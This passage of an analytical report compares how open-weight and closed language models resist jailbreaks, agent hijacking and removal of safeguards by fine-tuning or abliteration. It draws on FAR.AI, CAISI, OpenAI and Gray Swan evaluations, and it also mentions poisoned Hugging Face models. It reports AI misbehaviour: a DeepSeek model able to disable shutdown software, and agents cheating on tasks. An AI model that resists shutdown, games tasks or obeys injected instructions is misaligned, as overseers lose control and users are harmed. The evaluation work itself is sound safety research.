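| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The counts cover attacks that were universal in at least one domain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 works in every domain, but according to the technical report, neither search found an attack on that model that was universal in biology.

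All four models received the same attacks and requests through their developers' APIs, and the same automated judges scored the answers. In the first stage, Claude and GPT ran with medium reasoning, while Grok and Gemini ran with high. The researchers argue that less reasoning generally makes a model easier to jailbreak, so this difference should have worked against Claude and GPT, the two models that did best.

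The filters differed between models. When the researchers sent the requests without any attack, the API blocked every request to Claude Fable 5 before the model could answer. The leaderboard is therefore strong evidence about Anthropic's service but provides little evidence about the underlying model. In biology, all four APIs blocked at least 80% of the plain requests, and random search found no universal attack on any of the models, so a test of biology alone would have ranked all four equally.

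Davies reports a similar contrast from the UK AI Security Institute, where jailbreaking one model took about five hours for a narrow category of biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Davies attributes the difference to companies' investment in protecting a few high-risk areas.

The results depend on the tester's skill. On Grok, 6.3% of random combinations were universal in at least one domain, compared with 77% of the expert's combinations. On Gemini, the shares were 1.8% and 46%. A skilled attacker would therefore need to try far fewer attacks, so the published costs would be much too high for them. The costs also leave out the work of building FAR.AI's toolkit, so they would be too low for someone without it.

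The attacker's skill changed the success rates more than it changed their ranking. Across the ten combinations of domain and vulnerable model, the success rates of random and expert attacks had a rank correlation of 0.93. The expert mostly exploited the same weak points, but more efficiently.

The cost also depends on how the tester defines it. For cyber requests to Grok 4.5, FAR.AI's launch article gives $24. The technical report gives $206 for an attacker who screens each attack cheaply before testing it fully, and $954 for one who tests every attack fully. The launch article omits the two higher figures, so a reader who compares its $24 with another study's estimate could easily be off by a factor of 40.

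The price of the API also affects the score. If two models are equally hard to jailbreak but one costs twice as much per attempt, the more expensive one will appear twice as robust. This would be a particular problem for open-weight models, since the cost of an attempt depends on the attacker's hardware or choice of host.

A score of "over $14,000" means only that random search found no universal attack, not that finding one would cost that much. With no successes in 1,000 random attacks, the true share of universal attacks is probably below 0.3%, but that could still be as many as 300,000 out of 100 million combinations.

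The leaderboard also leaves out adaptive attacks, which the researchers considered too expensive to run at this scale. FAR.AI itself calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, someone has since found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

### Why DeepSeek-V4-Pro has no place on the cost scale

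FAR.AI had tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro two months before it launched the leaderboard. Struppek and colleagues recorded how long each of three attacks took to prepare:

| Attack | What the attacker must control | Preparation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak | User's prompt | 15 minutes | 100% |
| False claim of authority | User's prompt and system prompt | 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Opening words written for the model | Both prompts and the start of the answer | 150 minutes | 99.6% |

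The DeepSeek test and the leaderboard don't show whether DeepSeek-V4-Pro is easier to break than Grok 4.5, because their methods differ. The DeepSeek test used three chosen attacks and measured time, while the leaderboard used 1,500 combinations and estimated the cost in dollars. Fifteen minutes of someone's time can't be compared directly with $58 of API charges. The DeepSeek test also included an attack that requires control over the start of the model's answer, which not every commercial API allows.

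Attack success rates against DeepSeek were far above the 75% threshold, which suggests it would fail the leaderboard's standard. FAR.AI also used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write many of the leaderboard's harmful requests. Running the same 1,500 combinations on DeepSeek would give a proper comparison with the closed models.

### The same attacks or the same effort

Even when every model faces the same attacks, the ranking depends on which attacks the tester picks. Suppose one attack succeeds on half of all requests to model J and a tenth of those to model K, while a second attack does the reverse. A test with only the first attack makes K look five times as safe as J, and a test with only the second reverses the ranking. If the tester uses the more effective attack on each model, the success rate is 50% for both.

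*AI Security Leaderboard* reports that some techniques raised success rates on both Grok and Gemini in every domain, while others helped only in some cases. The expert didn't tailor the 500 attacks to any one model, so a tester who did would probably find more weaknesses.

For an update to its security index, the security company CalypsoAI generated 10,000 prompts while looking for the best way to apply each attack to various models. Average scores on the index fell by 12.5%. The update also added a new kind of attack, so tailoring attacks to models may not explain the whole fall.

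Spending the same effort attacking each model avoids favouring models that happen to resist a common list of attacks, but it is hard to decide what counts as effort. If an attempt costs 5 cents through an API and half a cent on the tester's own machine, a $1,000 budget buys 20,000 attempts on the closed model and 200,000 on the open-weight one. Equal spending shows what an attacker with $1,000 could do, but equal numbers of attempts give a better comparison of the models themselves.

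Even if testers spend the same number of hours on each model, they may not test them all equally thoroughly. A tester who has spent a year studying Llama will probably find its weaknesses faster than Claude's. Assigning several testers to the models at random would reduce this problem, though few organisations have enough experts to do this.

The most informative design would use both approaches. The tester would first run a common set of attacks on every model, then spend a fixed budget looking for the best attack on each one. They would publish the two results separately, with the hours, attempts and money spent. If the question is about misuse, the second stage should let the tester use the open-weight model's weights to search for attacks, because a real attacker could do the same. Retraining the model to remove its refusals needs a separate test.

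The tester should compute the final score on requests that weren't used to choose the attack. If an attack did best among hundreds on one set of requests, part of its success was probably luck, and that part is likely to grow with the number of attacks tried on the model. If the tester tries ten times as many attacks on the open-weight model because attempts are cheaper, reusing the same requests for the final score would exaggerate the open-weight model's weakness more than the closed model's.

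## What prompt tests miss when the weights can be changed

The attacks described so far don't change a model's weights. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also change its weights, so a low attack success rate (ASR) in prompt tests doesn't limit what they can make the model do.

In July 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model resisted public jailbreaks moderately well. But in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI warns that people who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, however robust. Because CAISI tested no version with the refusals removed, its results show only how easily someone could misuse the model through prompts, and it calls them a lower bound.

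A high ASR is still informative, because an attacker who can succeed with ordinary prompts, as was the case against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, doesn't need to change the weights. A low ASR doesn't show what would happen if someone changed them.

### How owners remove refusals

Fine-tuning can remove refusals by training the model further on examples of harmful requests with compliant answers. Refusal ablation, often called abliteration, removes them without further training. It finds a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanies refusals, then edits the weights so that the model can no longer produce that pattern.

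Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (*TamperBench*, 2026) tried nine kinds of modification on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. They scored the modified models from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT, described earlier. They counted a modified model only if it kept at least 90% of its original MMLU-Pro score, since a model that complies but has lost much of its ability is little use to an attacker. Every one of the 21 models scored above 0.74 after at least one kind of modification.

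The modifications also wiped out differences between models. Two versions of Mistral 7B started at 0.31 and 0.64. Afterwards, the worst scores of all the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and no added defences were between 0.86 and 0.90. A ranking of the original models would have been almost worthless for predicting what an owner could get from them. (The Mistral version that started at 0.31 probably scored low because it followed instructions badly, so it may never have been the safer one.)

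Some developers and researchers have tried to train models to resist modification. One defence, TAR, lowered the worst score of a Llama 3 model by 0.12, but it also reduced the model's MMLU-Pro score from 45% to about 18%. Another, Booster, cut Qwen3 8B's score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07 when Hossain and colleagues limited the attacker to a short training run with very little harmful data. Neither defence brought any model's score below 0.82 against a full-strength attack in that experiment.

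One explanation, from *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026), is that safeguards which suppress compliance but leave the harmful knowledge in place remain vulnerable even to attacks that involve no training.

### Who attacks whom

Whether this matters for a given user depends on who the attacker is and whether they control the weights.

| Attacker | Likely victim | Controls the weights? | What a prompt test is worth |
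|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of a downloaded model | People outside | Yes | Shows only the minimum risk |
| Customer of a company that hosts the model | The company or people outside | No | Covers the main line of attack |
| Third party who plants instructions in an email or web page | The model's user | No | Useful if it tests injections |
| Someone who publishes an altered copy | Whoever downloads it | Yes, before the download | Nothing, unless the tester uses the altered copy |

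**A malicious owner.** In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, that its creator had marketed as "abliterated for offensive cyber". *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the same creator still offered another stripped version, which by the creator's own account refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. How well the original resisted jailbreaks doesn't matter to a buyer who wants to use such a model to break into a company's network.

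When FAR.AI attacked DeepSeek-V4-Pro through DeepSeek's own API, the testers couldn't change the weights, so better resistance to prompts would have helped. But a company that hosts a model can also weaken it on purpose. The startup Abliteration removed the refusals from GLM-5.3 and sells the result to developers who find mainstream models too cautious, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 (*AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型*, 2026). Test results for a model therefore apply to a hosted service only if the host runs the same version.

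CAISI also had GLM-5.2 work as an office assistant in a simulated workspace, with malicious instructions hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents. The attacker here is a third party. The person running the model is the one at risk, and so has every reason to leave its defences in place. None of the 31 public attacks worked on GLM-5.2, which was good news for such users.

By late November 2026, people had downloaded five maliciously altered "uncensored" models from Hugging Face 2,428 times, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). Two contained a program that lets an outsider take over the computer, and three came with instructions for AI coding agents to download and run a script. The victims were the people who downloaded the models, and even a perfect jailbreak score for the original model would not have protected them.

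### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

Once a malicious owner has stopped a model from refusing, the risk depends on what the model can do. OpenAI tried to estimate this before it released GPT-OSS in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined a skilled team that could spend at least a million dollars on computing but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They then acted as that team, using GPT-OSS 120B.

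They first used reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model for some answers over others, to train the model to comply with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general ability. They then tried to make the model more skilled at biology, by training it with a web browser and specialist material, and at cybersecurity, by training it on 264 challenges from hacking competitions.

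They compared the result with OpenAI's closed o3. In biology, they also compared it with three open-weight models, and they used a version of o3 that didn't refuse, to approximate what an attacker might get from o3 with jailbreaks.

| Tests | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, four of OpenAI's tests | One point better on one test, worse on the rest | Generally the best, often by little |
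| Biology, four tests from the non-profit SecureBio | About equal on average | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing |
| Cybersecurity | No better on any test | Not compared |

One of the biology tests required long written answers about biological threats. The released model scored zero because it always refused, but the retrained model beat the human experts' baseline. A tester who looked only at the released model might have concluded that it could not help an attacker.

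Retraining achieved very little in cybersecurity because the original model had never refused those tasks. It mostly failed for more general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon. Changing the weights seems to help an attacker most when a model already has an ability but refuses to use it.

OpenAI also tried to limit what GPT-OSS knew by filtering its training data and roughly halving the amount of some biology material. Removing knowledge could in principle be a sturdier safeguard than refusals. But GPT-OSS did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model without the same reduction, so this attempt doesn't seem to have removed much knowledge.

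According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach its "High" threshold for biological, chemical or cyber risk. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

Wallace and colleagues retrained GPT-OSS but not the open-weight models they compared it with. That probably exaggerates how much GPT-OSS added to what attackers could already download, and so makes the case for release look weaker than it was. But the training sets were small and the tools basic, so a real attacker might get more out of the model. The researchers also point out that a series of releases could each add a little and together make dangerous abilities freely available.

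Open-weight models have improved a great deal since then. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) describes tests by Anthropic in which GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for a known browser flaw in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic had judged too dangerous for public release, did so in 56 of 410, a difference well within chance. OpenAI's reassuring result for GPT-OSS therefore can't be applied to newer models, though the same method can be used to test them.

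### Measuring the safety gap

Few outsiders have OpenAI's budget. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, published free software from FAR.AI that removes a model's safeguards by fine-tuning or refusal ablation and tests it before and after. It measures:

- **knowledge**, as accuracy on multiple-choice questions related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons but mild enough that models rarely refuse them;
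- **compliance**, as the share of 1,111 openly dangerous requests that the model answers;
- **quality**, as another model's ratings of its answers to 100 harmless trivia questions.

The toolkit then combines knowledge and compliance:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

safety gap = capability without safeguards − capability with safeguards

Dombrowski and colleagues tried this on Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. The original models typically answered fewer than 5% of the dangerous biology requests, while the models without safeguards answered up to 95%. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, which ranged from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. The safeguards had therefore been blocking access to the knowledge without reducing it.

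Suppose both of those models answer 4% of dangerous requests with safeguards and 95% without, a difference of 0.91. They would score the same on a refusal test. But the safety gap is 0.55 × 0.91, or 0.50, for the small model and 0.85 × 0.91, or 0.77, for the large one. Removing the large model's safeguards does more damage because it knows more.

The formula probably understates that difference because it counts lucky guesses on four-option questions as knowledge. With the chance correction used earlier for altered prompts, the accuracies become 40% and 80%, and the gaps become 0.36 and 0.73. This makes the large model's gap twice the small model's, up from one and a half times.

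A small gap between the original and modified models isn't necessarily a good sign. Llama 3.3 70B complied much more often than its relatives before anyone modified it, which left less room for an increase. The risk from malicious owners depends on the model's capability without safeguards, not on the size of the gap.

The product leaves out the quality scores, so two stripped models with the same effective dangerous capability might differ in how useful they are to an attacker. Fine-tuning made answers to the trivia questions 10 to 30 points worse, while refusal ablation barely affected them. The product also assumes that a model does as well on dangerous questions as on mild ones, which the researchers acknowledge could overestimate the danger. They had little choice but to use mild questions, since publishing dangerous ones with correct answers would itself be a risk.

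### Are prompt comparisons pointless for open models?

Any owner can remove an open-weight model's refusals, so comparing how well these models refuse is largely pointless when the owner is malicious. The comparison still matters for the many people who use open-weight models that someone else has set up, because they can't change anything except what they type. A school choosing between two open-weight models for a homework helper should care a lot if one of them gives pupils advice on self-harm and the other doesn't, even though a stranger with a copy could remove the refusals from both.

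The school needs to test the version it will use. Hossain and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data also made models more likely to answer harmful requests. If the school fine-tunes its model on past homework, the developer's published refusal scores may no longer apply.

Another reply is that removing safeguards takes some skill, which is partly true. When the TamperBench researchers pushed for maximum compliance and ignored side effects, one method cut Qwen3 8B's score on MMLU-Pro from 59% to 18%. Large models are also expensive to modify. Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200, which would deter some casual users but is unlikely to deter a criminal gang.

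However, only one person needs the skill if they share the result. Stokel-Walker reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having had their safeguards removed. The skill needed is therefore a much better argument in the first days after a release than once stripped copies are available. Even then, users have to trust whoever made the copy, and the five booby-trapped models show that this can be a mistake.

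It is harder to know how much harm stripped models do. In *GLM-5.3*, Blanco (2026) reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert observed that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but a month is a short time, and investigators may never learn which model an attacker ran on a private machine.

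### Fine-tuning services, fixes and inspection

Customers can sometimes modify closed models too. Some companies offer fine-tuning, in which the customer supplies examples and the company trains a private version of the model on them. The company can screen the examples, adjust the training or repair the model afterwards, but Hossain and colleagues cite research in which attackers got past the screening by disguising harmful data or mixing a little of it with harmless data. A closed model's jailbreak score therefore covers only the standard version. The company can still withdraw a modified version, because it runs on the company's own servers.

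Nobody can withdraw a downloaded copy of an open-weight model. Its developer can publish a safer version, but owners have to install it themselves, and malicious ones won't. Removing infected files from a website also has limited effect. Hugging Face had disabled all five infected models by November 29, but KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) notes that people who had already downloaded one still had it. One of the files was also still available from Ollama, another service for downloading models.

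Honest users also value this permanence. Vonk, who often argues for running models at home, likes that nobody can take them away, raise their price or quietly change them.

Open weights also let outsiders look for problems. Hossain's and Dombrowski's teams could remove safeguards and measure the results without any developer's permission, which nobody outside OpenAI could have done with o3. The evidence that safeguards are easy to remove comes mostly from open-weight models, partly because those are the models whose weights independent researchers can change.

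何 (2026), in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, reports that the cybersecurity expert Alan Woodward worries about the free distribution of stripped models but accepts that they also help security professionals investigate vulnerabilities. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts that such benefits outweigh the risks. Andrew Arditi, whose research laid the foundations for abliteration, wants people to be able to customise a model without removing all its safeguards. The defences that Hossain and colleagues tested can't yet make this possible, because none withstood the full range of attacks while leaving the model as useful as before.

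## Whether openness explains the measured gap

Publishing a model's weights doesn't change them. If a company released a closed model, a downloaded copy would respond to prompts the same way as the bare model behind the API, given the same settings. Openness can therefore affect a prompt test only indirectly. Testers may run the open copy without filters or use its weights to search for attacks, and the developer may have trained the model differently because it planned to publish it.

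Factors other than openness can also cause a gap between the two groups. The companies that publish weights might spend less on safety training, or make smaller or less capable models. The headline of an October 2026 CBS News article, *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, describes the whole group as weaker. That could be true of the available models and still mislead readers about the cause.

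### How a few developers can produce a gap

Suppose two developers, P and Q, have five models each. P trains its models carefully, and attacks succeed on 10% of requests to each. Q is careless, and attacks succeed on 50%. P mostly keeps its weights private, while Q mostly publishes them.

| | Open-weight models | Closed models | ASR of each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer P | 1 | 4 | 10% |
| Developer Q | 4 | 1 | 50% |
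| Average ASR of the group | 42% | 18% | |

The open-weight group looks 24 points worse, although neither developer's open models are weaker than its closed ones. Testing more models from P and Q in the same proportions would make the 24-point gap look more certain, but it would not show whether openness explains the gap.

Something similar happens in the six HarmBench scores from HELM Safety that the Future of Life Institute retrieved in November 2025. Higher scores are safer, and the two open-weight models, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek R1, fell between closed models that ranged from 0.40 (Grok 4) to 0.98 (GPT-5). The size of the closed group's lead depends on which companies it includes:

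| Closed models counted | Closed average | Open average | Closed lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| All except Grok 4 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Only Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 | 0.53 | 0.57 | −0.04 |

OpenAI and Anthropic account for the whole of the closed group's lead. Without them, the open-weight models come out slightly ahead.

Six models are also too few to support a claim about openness. There are 15 ways to pick two models out of six, and in five of them the pair's average is at least as low as that of Llama and DeepSeek. Labelling two of the models "open" at random would therefore produce a gap at least this large a third of the time. Release dates may matter too, since DeepSeek R1 came out in January 2025 and GPT-5 in August. HELM had no results for Z.ai's open-weight GLM-4.6 or Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max, either of which would have helped separate the effect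 of openness from that of country.

On newer HarmBench tests, some open-weight models score about as well as a leading closed one. In Ubicloud's 2026 study, Claude Opus 4.8 and the open-weight Kimi K2.6 and Nemotron 3 Ultra each refused 96% to 99% of requests, while DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 84%. Kimi and DeepSeek are both Chinese and open-weight, so neither country of origin nor openness explains the difference between them.

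These scores may overstate the open-weight models' robustness, however. HarmBench is an old public test, and all three models fell well behind Claude when Ubicloud's testers switched to adaptive attacks. But Claude was the only closed model in the study, so a buyer can't tell from the results whether the open-weight models would also have fallen behind Grok.

### Size and safety training

Models in the same group can differ greatly in size and training. *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (Downey-Webb, Jogunola and Ajao, 2025) compared two open-weight models, Llama 2 7B and Microsoft's Phi-2, with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. All four are now obsolete. It concludes that open models can be at least as secure as commercial ones, which fits the average attack success rates of 3.4% for Llama 2 and 3.5% for GPT-4.

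Those averages cover different attacks. Prompts written by people were the only kind that all four models faced on equal terms:

| Model | Weights | ASR, human-written attacks | Judge's agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Open | 1.5% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 | Closed | 2.0% | 90% |
| GPT-4 | Closed | 4.0% | 70% |
| Phi-2 | Open | 7.0% | 20% |

Open-weight models rank both first and last. With 200 requests per attack, Llama 2 and GPT-4 differ by only five requests, which is too small a difference to rule out chance. Phi-2 worsens the open group's average, but it has only 2.7 billion parameters, and Microsoft released it without the human-feedback training that most chat models get. Its score is also doubtful, because human reviewers disagreed with the automated judge on most of the Phi-2 answers they checked.

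In a more recent comparison, Chang and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and DeepSeek V3.1 in the same way. Attacks over several turns succeeded 40% of the time against GPT-OSS 20B and 80% of the time against DeepSeek V3.1. Both models are open, so openness can't explain the difference. Training is the most likely explanation, since GPT-OSS 20B is by far the smaller model and greater size therefore can't account for its robustness.

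### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

The most widely quoted evidence against an open-weight developer is a September 2025 evaluation by CAISI, the US government centre that later assessed GLM-5.2. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4).

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports two main security results for R1-0528, which CAISI calls DeepSeek's most secure model. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than US frontier models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the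 US reference models.

The figure of 12 is a ratio, so it doesn't show how often the agents failed. Failure rates of 1% and 12% would give the same ratio as rates of 5% and 60%. Press reports supply some of the missing rates, and the gaps are too large to dismiss, whatever their cause. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that R1 tried to steal two-factor login codes in 37% of tests and the US models in 4%. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that V3.1 produced phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts, while the leading US model produced none.

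GPT-OSS could help separate the effect of openness from the effect of the developer, because it is an open-weight model from a company best known for closed ones. NIST lists it among the reference models for the evaluation as a whole but doesn't name the models behind each security result, so it is unclear whether the averages include GPT-OSS. The hijacking comparison is with "U.S. frontier models", which may exclude it, and the jailbreak comparison is with "U.S. reference models", which may include it.

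If GPT-OSS was included, the jailbreak result is strong evidence that openness wasn't the main cause of the gap. If the 8% is a simple average of all four US models, GPT-OSS responded to at most 32% of the requests (4 × 8%), even if the other three refused everything. That is at least 62 points below DeepSeek's model, which is also open-weight. If GPT-OSS was left out, every open model in the comparison came from one Chinese company and every closed model came from one of two American companies, so openness, country or DeepSeek's own training could explain the result equally well.

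Ticong writes that CAISI ran the models from local weights rather than through the vendors' APIs. That is possible for DeepSeek and GPT-OSS but unlikely for GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Opus 4, whose weights aren't public. In its 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI accessed the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud APIs and ran the open-weight models on its own servers. If it did the same in 2025, the companies' filters may have contributed to the 8%.

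CAISI did not isolate the effect of openness, nor was it trying to. The White House's AI Action Plan had directed it to evaluate Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary presented the results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI". The evaluation is good evidence that a company choosing an agent in late 2025 should have been wary of DeepSeek, but much weaker evidence about open-weight models in general.

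### The mixed results for GLM-5.2

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 in July 2026 was less one-sided. Besides the public hijacking attacks, none of which worked, it included these tests:

| Test | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|
| Automated search for new hijacking attacks | Held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the US closed models |
| 30 openly malicious cyber requests | Refused most, even with the best of 30 public jailbreaks |
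| 10 tasks in which an agent builds a software exploit | Refused none |
| Sensitive biology questions | Answered fewer than other Chinese models but many more than the US models |

The two cyber results may differ because the 30 requests each stated a malicious purpose, while the exploit tasks did not. GLM-5.2 seems to have refused requests that sounded criminal and helped with similar work that didn't. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, so a tester who counted only compliance could overestimate how much the jailbreaks helped an attacker.

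The open-weight models in these tests (GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6) were all Chinese, and the closed ones were all American. CAISI also left the American companies' filters on, including any specialised classifiers, and added none to the Chinese models. This is a reasonable comparison of what the public can get from each, but the gap on biology questions could come from openness, country, training or a single biology filter.

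The differences within the Chinese group are more revealing, because all of those models were open and ran without added filters. GLM-5.2 did better than the others on hijacking and biology. The hijacking result is somewhat tentative, because the automated search covered only one malicious task and one route into the agent, with five runs per model.

A developer's record can also change quickly. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, September 2026) reported that simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, and they compared protected Claude models with a model anyone can run unprotected. Their result shows which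 is easier to misuse, but not how much of the difference is due to training.

DeepSeek seems to have moved in the other direction. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) describes tests by a Chinese AI-safety group that found stronger safety controls in the company's latest model than in earlier ones. The model could still disable software meant to shut it down and follow deceptive instructions during long tasks. Even so, anyone who uses R1 to represent DeepSeek, or open-weight models generally, is relying on evidence nearly two years old.

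### The trackers of December 2026

*New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported on December 2, 2026 that a new tracker had found large differences in how leading models behave as agents, with open models doing worst. The tracker is probably Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, because the article is tagged with the name of Zico Kolter, a co-founder of the company. Gray Swan is a security company that pays people to attack AI models, and the latest version of its contest offers $300,000 in prize money (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

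The tracker combines 17 private benchmarks with the results of 19 public contests. The benchmarks measure how well safeguards resist jailbreaks and how agents behave during ordinary work. One records how often an agent cheats on a task, averaged over 25 scenarios. In the contests, participants don't know which model they are attacking, so a model's reputation can't influence how hard they try.

In the November 16 to 27 contest, which included 24 models, Gray Swan found that attacks succeeded most often against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, from NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron line (11.4% of attempts), and least often against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra (0.3%). These results fit the claim that open-weight models are easier to break, but one model's result doesn't show how open-weight models did as a group, and the tracker's overview doesn't give averages for open and closed models.

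The closed models also differ widely from one another. On the cheating test, Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in 0.8%. FAR.AI's cost estimates in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* show a similar split among closed models under attack.

An earlier contest in hijacking agents gave similar evidence. According to NIST, CAISI worked on it with Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and several developers. Participants hijacked all 13 models at least once, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Since both are closed models, the rate for every open-weight model in the contest fell between those of two closed ones.

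Arena, a company that ranks models by users' votes, published an agent safety ranking of 15 models, all open-weight, on December 3. The company is unrelated to Gray Swan's contests of the same name. According to 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), Arena picked 735 dangerous requests about hacking, fraud and invasion of privacy from 180,000 real conversations. It gave each request to each model five times in a sandbox with no internet access, and other models judged whether the agent had helped.

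| | Share of runs in which the agent helped |
|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines, US) | 3.6% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot, China) | 8.4% |
| Average of the 15 models | About 15% |
| M3.1 Flash (MiniMax, China) | 44.2% |

In Arena's tests of harmful requests from users, the worst open-weight model helped 12 times as often as the best. CAISI happened to find the same ratio between DeepSeek and US frontier models, although it tested hijacking by outsiders. A 12-fold difference can therefore arise even between two models whose weights are both public. Leaving out MiniMax alone would lower the group average from about 15% to about 13%.

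Arena has not tested any closed models, so its scores don't measure their robustness. Arena plans to test some with the same method. Its results also show that agents need different scoring from chatbots. In 29.5% of cases, the model used a tool before eventually refusing, and a tester who looked only at the final message would count those cases as safe.

### When a safety score measures capability

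A closed model may get a better safety score because it is more capable in general. Ren and colleagues (2024) tested how common this is in *Safetywashing*. They used principal component analysis to reduce dozens of models' results on tests of general ability to one number per model, chosen to best summarise the differences between models. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark correlated with that number. Many correlated closely, so a company could present an ordinary gain in ability as progress on safety, which is the practice the title refers to.

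If a safety test tracks capability, a less capable group will score worse on it even if its developers are just as careful:

gap due to capability = change in safety score per point of capability × difference in capability

Epoch AI, a research group, measures capability with an index that combines many benchmarks. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have scored an average of 8 points below the best closed ones on this index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If a safety score rose by half a point for every point on the index, the difference in capability alone would put the open-weight models 4 points lower on safety.

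This is a serious problem for tests of truthfulness or of accuracy under altered prompts, because a model needs capability to do well on them. It seems a smaller problem for jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute's data, mentioned earlier, show only a weak link between capability and resistance to attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst in the hijacking contest, although it was one of the more capable models there. So the closed models' higher capability probably doesn't explain most of their lead in attack tests.

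Low capability can also make a model look safer, as with the coded requests discussed earlier, so correcting for capability could either widen or narrow the gap between open and closed models.

### Choosing models to compare

A tester can reduce these problems by comparing models that are alike in some other respect, though each way of matching them has its own weakness.

| Match by | Question it suits | Main weakness |
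|---|---|---|
| Release date | What can a buyer get now? | The open-weight model is usually less capable |
| Size | Does training matter more than scale? | Most companies don't disclose the size of closed models |
| Capability | Are equally able models equally safe? | The closed model is usually older |
| Price | What does a fixed budget buy? | Openness itself can affect the price |

The choice between matching models by date and matching them by capability matters more the further open-weight models lag behind commercial ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the general lag at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates a longer lag on cyber tasks, based on GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index.

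Government testers get similar figures. The most capable models in cyber tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) have always been closed. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months* reports the institute's estimate that open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro trail closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

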